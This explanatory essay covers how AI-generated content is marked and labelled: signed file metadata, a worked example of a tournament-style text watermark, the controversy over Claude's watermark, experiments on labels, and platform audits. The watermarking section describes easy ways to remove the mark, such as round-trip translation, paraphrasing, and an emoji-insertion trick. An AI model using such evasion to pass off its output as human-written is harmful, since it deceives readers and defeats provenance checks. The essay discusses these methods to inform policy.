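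Claude attaches a signed note to image files such as PNGs and JPEGs to mark them as AI-generated, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, and the company offers a free tool for reading it. The signature makes the note hard to forge, but taking a screenshot, converting the file or saving it again can remove it. Social platforms also remove such markers. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight large platforms, all of them stripped its marker, according to the AI Incident Database. From 2027, California's AI Transparency Act will require large platforms to stop removing these markers, as far as that is technically feasible.

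A missing record is therefore very weak evidence. The stranger's "leaked" copy of the mayor video would have no record, but neither would most genuine footage. Signed records may be more useful for authenticating real recordings than for exposing fakes. A deceiver wants to strip the mark from a fake, but a waiter whose phone signed his video of the bribe has good reason to keep the signature, unless he needs to stay anonymous. Even a signature isn't conclusive, because people have already hacked C2PA in some high-end phones, as Edwards (2026) notes in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*

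### A text watermark, step by step

Plain text cannot carry a signed note, because copying the text into an email leaves the file's metadata behind. Anthropic therefore puts a statistical pattern into Claude's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google already used in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains Google's version in detail.

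A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and then draws one at random. The watermark changes where the randomness comes from. A small version with three rounds works like this:

1. Software combines a secret key with the four tokens just written to produce a number called the *seed*.
2. The seed fixes three scores, each 0 or 1, for every token the model could write next. Anyone with the key can calculate the same scores later.
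3. The software draws eight candidates using the model's normal probabilities, so likely tokens may appear several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The higher score wins, and a random choice settles ties. Each round uses a different score, and the model writes the final winner.

Anthropic's example is the sentence "The weather today was cold and …". Suppose the model is considering three words, and the key and the preceding words "today was cold and" give them these scores:

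| Word | Model's probability | Times drawn | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, "overcast" beats "grey", "grey" is paired with another "grey", and "windy" beats "grey". In the last pair, "overcast" ties with "windy" and wins by chance. In round 2, the two copies of "overcast" are paired with each other, and "grey" beats "windy". In the final, "overcast" beats "grey", so the model writes "overcast". Its three scores average 0.67.

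If the preceding four words were different, the scores would change and "grey" might win. Dathathri and colleagues show that when candidates compete in pairs, each word wins exactly as often, averaged over all seeds, as the model would have chosen it without the scoring.

To check a text, a detector recalculates the scores of every word and averages them. It needs the key but not the model or the user's prompt. Text written without knowledge of the scores averages about 0.5, while watermarked text averages more because the tournament favours high scores. An average of 0.55 is stronger evidence of a watermark in a longer text, because the average for unmarked text varies less as the text gets longer. With three scores per word, the average for *N* unmarked words has a standard deviation of 0.5 / √(3*N*).

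| Length of text | Standard deviation | Distance of 0.55 from 0.5 | Chance that unmarked text scores this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0.041 | 1.2 standard deviations | About 11% |
| 200 words | 0.020 | 2.4 standard deviations | About 0.7% |
| 1,000 words | 0.009 | 5.5 standard deviations | About 1 in 50 million |

Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments, which provides more evidence per word, though each extra round adds less than the one before.

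The watermark only works where more than one next word would be suitable. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the only right continuation is "Mathematica", so the tournament has no alternatives to choose from. Factual passages and computer code offer fewer alternatives, so their watermark is weaker.

Editing weakens the mark further. Changing one word spoils that word's score and the seeds for the next four. Changing every tenth word would therefore remove the mark from half the text and lower the average from 0.55 to about 0.525. A 200-word passage would then provide no stronger evidence of a mark than the 50-word passage in the table, and restoring the original confidence would take about 800 words.

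Removing the watermark completely takes little skill. Aaronson mentions in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that someone can translate the text into another language and back, or paraphrase it with an open model. Another trick is to ask the model for an emoji between the words and then delete the emojis. The detector then calculates the wrong scores, because the original ones depended on the deleted tokens.

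Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, devised an early watermark of this kind at OpenAI in 2022. He says OpenAI's leaders decided not to use it, mainly because they feared losing customers to a competitor without one. A legal duty to watermark removes much of that worry because it applies to competitors too. The duty is much harder to enforce when people run models on their own computers, because those people control how the model selects its words.

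Companies also use different keys, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Gemini. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen AI companies, found them for only six, and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### The argument over Claude's watermark

All 19 models on Anthropic's current list carry the text watermark, although it may be unreliable in six older ones if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. Etzioni (2026) stresses in *Etzioni on AI* that users didn't opt in, can't see the mark and can't turn it off.

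Some critics say watermarking makes Claude write worse. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), John Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a method that favours some words to create a hidden pattern must sometimes reject the best one. He describes a watermark that makes words on a secret "green" list more likely. Some watermarks do work that way and can affect quality.

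Aaronson's reply is convincing for the kind of watermark Anthropic describes. Claude was already drawing words at random from a set of reasonable candidates, so an unwatermarked answer isn't the single best answer either. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no significant difference in how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Gruber fairly objects that nobody clicks thumbs-down over a slightly worse synonym, but raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side found no significant difference either. Google's method has one measurable drawback, which is that a model's answers to the same question become somewhat more alike.

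Masnick (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, published on the technology site Techdirt. Masnick thinks that fears of deepfakes have been overblown, and that people hostile to any use of AI will use detectors to accuse others of cheating. A watermark shows them only whether somebody used AI, when what matters is how they used it. The EU doesn't require marks on text that a model has only corrected, but Claude's watermark applies to that text too. Masnick also doubts that Anthropic needed to introduce the watermark worldwide, since websites often adapt to local laws.

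Edwards replies that the AI Act allows, but doesn't require, a company to mark AI-assisted text. If companies could mark only text that came entirely from AI, she argues, the rule would lose most of its use as an alert that a text *may* be artificial or altered. She blames readers who assume too much from a mark, and notes that Anthropic says a mark doesn't establish who wrote something.

Anthropic adds that when Claude lightly proofreads a text, it usually contributes too few words for the mark to be detected. It says it launched the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. That is more plausible than Masnick allows, because blocking a website in France doesn't stop someone in Canada from emailing Claude's text to France.

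Translation is the hardest case for Edwards. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and asks Claude to translate it, the whole translation is watermarked because Claude chooses every English word. A detector can't distinguish this translation from an essay that Claude wrote itself. Longer texts reduce false alarms caused by chance, but they don't help a detector make this distinction.

Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, finds it strange that a proofread email gets a mark while a publisher can print an entirely AI-written article without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it. If Claude wrote the article, it would also carry the hidden mark, so the contrast is smaller than it looks, but ordinary readers couldn't detect the mark. As of December 2026, Anthropic still limits access to its text detector to approved organisations such as regulators,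 news media, researchers and schools, plus some businesses. This may reduce careless accusations, but it also means the watermark doesn't directly inform most people who read Claude's text.

### Answers on request

A chatbot can disclose that it is artificial by answering truthfully when a user is unsure and asks "Are you an AI?", so the user doesn't need a detector. Gausen and colleagues describe two ways to make chatbots do this. Developers can reward honest answers about identity during training, or add a classifier that recognises the question and intervenes if the model's answer is wrong.

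Both methods work only if users ask whether they are talking to an AI, and a business can still suppress the answer in many current models with a single instruction. A fraudster can also choose a model that nobody has trained to disclose that it is an AI. Neither method helps people who see a model's output outside the conversation. If the town hall prints a letter that its chatbot wrote, the resident who receives it has no chatbot to ask whether an AI wrote it.

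### What labels do to belief and sharing

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, distinguish *process labels*, which explain how something was made, from *harm labels*, which warn that it may mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, they showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some saw no label, and others saw one in a small banner under the image. Participants said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claims.

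| Experiment and label | Key words on the label | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| First, "AI-Generated" | "generated using artificial intelligence" | −0.14 |
| First, "False" | "reviewed by independent fact-checkers" | −0.23 |
| First, "Manipulated" | "altered, manipulated, or fabricated" | −0.27 |
| Second, misleading and altered | "edited or digitally altered", "could mislead people" | −0.28 |
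| Second, misleading and AI-generated | "generated using artificial intelligence", "could mislead people" | −0.34 |

All the labels reduced belief, but only slightly. With the plain AI label, a typical participant's belief would fall from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and with the strongest label to about the 37th. Some participants said they hadn't noticed the banner, even though they saw only one post. In a busy feed, more people would probably miss it.

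The plain AI label did not significantly change whether people said they would share the post, but in the first experiment, the three labels that didn't mention AI made people less likely to say they would. People share things for entertainment as well as for information, so they may pass on an image they know is artificial. If the label is lost when they share it, the image can deceive the people who receive it.

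Labeling a written argument as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 Americans. Participants read a short AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes, that was attributed to an expert AI model, attributed to a human expert, or left unlabeled. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 percentage points. The label had no significant effect on that shift, although 92% of participants said they believed the label.

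The label hasn't necessarily failed here, because an argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, and the texts in this experiment were factual and logical. But a video of the mayor confessing persuades people by seeming to record an event, so its origin matters a great deal. An AI label should reduce belief most when people are treating something as a record or as personal testimony. Gallegos and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

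### Missing labels and implied authenticity

If a platform labels some fakes, viewers may conclude that unlabeled posts are real. Wittenberg and colleagues call this *implied authenticity*. They raise it as a risk but didn't test it, and they note that earlier research is divided.

The risk depends partly on how many fakes a platform misses. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images or videos on five platforms, which correctly labelled only 169 of them. It repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. The table below shows the results Indicator reported for the second audit. The last column is based on the assumptions that 20% of the images and videos on each platform are synthetic and that the platform never labels a real one by mistake.

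| Platform | Synthetic posts labelled | Chance that an unlabelled post is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | 8% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 11% |
| TikTok | About a third | 14% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 18% |
| A platform with no labels | 0% | 20% |

Viewers are therefore right to trust an unlabelled post only slightly more. On Instagram the risk falls from 20% to 18%, so treating a missing label as proof that a post is authentic is a serious mistake. The risk is probably higher for deceptive posts, because people who want to deceive will remove any mark they can.

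Some of the gaps arise because companies don't read each other's marks. IPTC, a standards body for news media, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's tools in the March audit. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, which has the same owner, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta records the origin in a different part of the file.

Audits of other people's posts give similar results. AI Forensics found labels on about half of the synthetic content in TikTok search results and 23% on Instagram, though the Instagram figure rests on only 13 posts. Viewers may also miss the labels that platforms do add. In The Washington Post's test of eight platforms, only YouTube added a warning, and it was inside the video's description.

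### "Made with AI" and "this did not happen"

A label about AI and a label about truth answer different questions, as four videos show:

| | The event happened | The event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the video | An honest reconstruction of a car crash | The satirist's flawless video of the mayor |
| A camera recorded it | The waiter's video of the real bribe | The impressionist's sketch |

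A "Made with AI" label identifies a video as AI-made, but viewers also need to know whether the event it shows really happened. Someone who sees a video of a mayor confessing, and learns only that it is AI-made, could reasonably think that it reconstructs a real confession.

In practice, people treat AI labels as evidence of falsehood. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the plain AI label reduced belief in the images' claims although it didn't mention whether they were true. Every image in those experiments was misleading, so viewers who made this inference were correct. If they made the same inference about the car crash, they might dismiss an accurate account.

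The waiter faces a similar problem if he uses an AI tool to brighten his dark footage. The tool may attach a record that AI processed the file, which the mayor can cite as evidence that the footage is fake. Claude's credentials show only that Claude helped to make or process a file. A more useful record would also describe the change, so that viewers could tell improved lighting from an invented bribe.

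Software can record how it made a file, but it can't establish whether the mayor confessed. The satirist knows, and can add the caption "Satire. The mayor never said this. Video made with AI." This caption may still leave some suspicion of bribery, as warnings did in the experiments on guilt. But it corrects the false belief that the video is most likely to cause, which an automatic mark can't do alone.

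### Four rules for signalling

Designers and lawmakers could follow several rules:

- **Always label.** Every synthetic work or AI conversation carries a notice. The maker doesn't have to guess who might be fooled, and regulators can easily check compliance. The cost is a large number of labels on harmless things. European broadcasters made this complaint in June 2026 about the EU's draft guidelines on deepfakes. EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) warns of "systematic over-labelling of trusted media content".
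- **Label in proportion to realism and stakes.** A synthetic sunset needs little or nothing, while a fake confession needs a prominent notice. This keeps strong labels rare enough to attract attention, but makers have to judge their own work, and they are bad judges of its realism because they already know it is fake. Stakes should count for more than realism, since crude fakes can also mislead people.
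- **Keep the signal inside the work.** The maker puts it in the picture, the script or the voice, where copying won't remove it.
- **Stay in character until sincerely asked.** This is close to Anthropic's rule for Claude's personas.

These rules can be combined because they cover different matters. For instance, a satirist could label only high-stakes videos and put each label inside the picture. The rules' strengths differ between satire, phone calls and companion chatbots.

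### Satire

If every imitation had to be labelled, a felt puppet would carry the same notice as a flawless video of a fake confession, though only the video needs one. Such a rule would also face the objection that compulsory labels ruin jokes. A better rule would require stronger signals when an imitation is more believable and could do more harm. The video would need a strong signal because viewers could believe the confession and it could end a career.

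In satire, the placement of the signal matters as much as its strength. Captions get lost in copying and large labels spoil the picture, so the best place for the signal may be in the dialogue. Suppose a parody video shows a mayor confessing to taking a bribe. If the mayor says "I took 400 garden gnomes and I would do it again", nobody can cut the joke without also cutting the confession. If the gnomes appear only at the end, someone can end the clip before that point and leave what looks like a real confession.

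The maker of a video can answer sincere questions about whether it is real. A satirist who plays along in the comments should still give a straight answer to anyone who seems to believe the confession. This would leave most of the joke intact. Anthony Novak did the opposite when he deleted comments pointing out that his police page was fake.

### A voice call

Suppose Sam, the town hall's invented clerk, starts answering the phone. An opening notice that Sam is artificial takes a few seconds and doesn't spoil a joke, so the case for always labelling is much stronger here than in satire. But a resident may hand the phone to a relative after the notice has played, so a proportionate rule would have Sam repeat it before high-stakes steps, such as taking a payment or giving advice about a legal deadline.

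If a hidden watermark in Sam's voice withstood compression, it could help investigators who later examined a recording. It wouldn't help the resident during the call, because the resident can't hear it. A slightly mechanical voice would give callers an audible signal throughout the call, but it might be tiring or hard to follow, especially for people with poor hearing. The town hall could reasonably choose a natural voice if it also gave the notice.

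Having the model say it is artificial when asked is a useful backup, because a resident can ask at any point without knowing about watermarks or apps. Staying in character until asked isn't enough by itself, because the resident called the town hall for advice rather than role-play, and many people will never ask.

These rules don't protect people from fraudsters who call with an AI voice, because fraudsters won't follow them. As notices from honest businesses become common, people may start to assume that a voice without one is human. This is another case of implied authenticity, and it could cost people more money on the phone than on social media. Someone who gets an unexpected request for money is safer hanging up and calling a number they already trust, whether or not the voice seems human.

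### A companion chatbot

People who use companion apps have chosen to talk to an artificial character, so an unobtrusive permanent label is usually enough at the start. Character.AI and Claude both show an "AI assistant" description in their chat windows. Such a label is easy to add and doesn't interrupt the conversation, though users will probably stop noticing it. Constant spoken or written reminders would be more noticeable but could hurt isolated people, as critics of California's law argue.

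How much labelling an AI companion needs depends more on what the user is about to do, such as travelling to meet it, than on how realistic it is. Users generally want a companion to seem lifelike, so realism alone is a poor reason to add more labels.

Signals inside the work matter mainly when the work leaves the app. If a companion sends a synthetic photograph of "herself" and the user shows it to a friend, the friend will see the label only if it is in the picture. A text watermark would do little for companions' messages, which are often short. As the 50-word example shows, a short passage provides weak evidence even to someone with the watermark's key.

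Staying in character until someone sincerely asks whether they are talking to an AI suits companions better than satire or phone calls, because a companion's user has agreed to the fiction and can leave it at any time. Companies could give users a button or a fixed phrase for stepping outside the story, which would make sincere questions easier to recognise. The model should still answer sincere questions asked in ordinary words, since someone who has begun to believe the character is real may never think to press the button.
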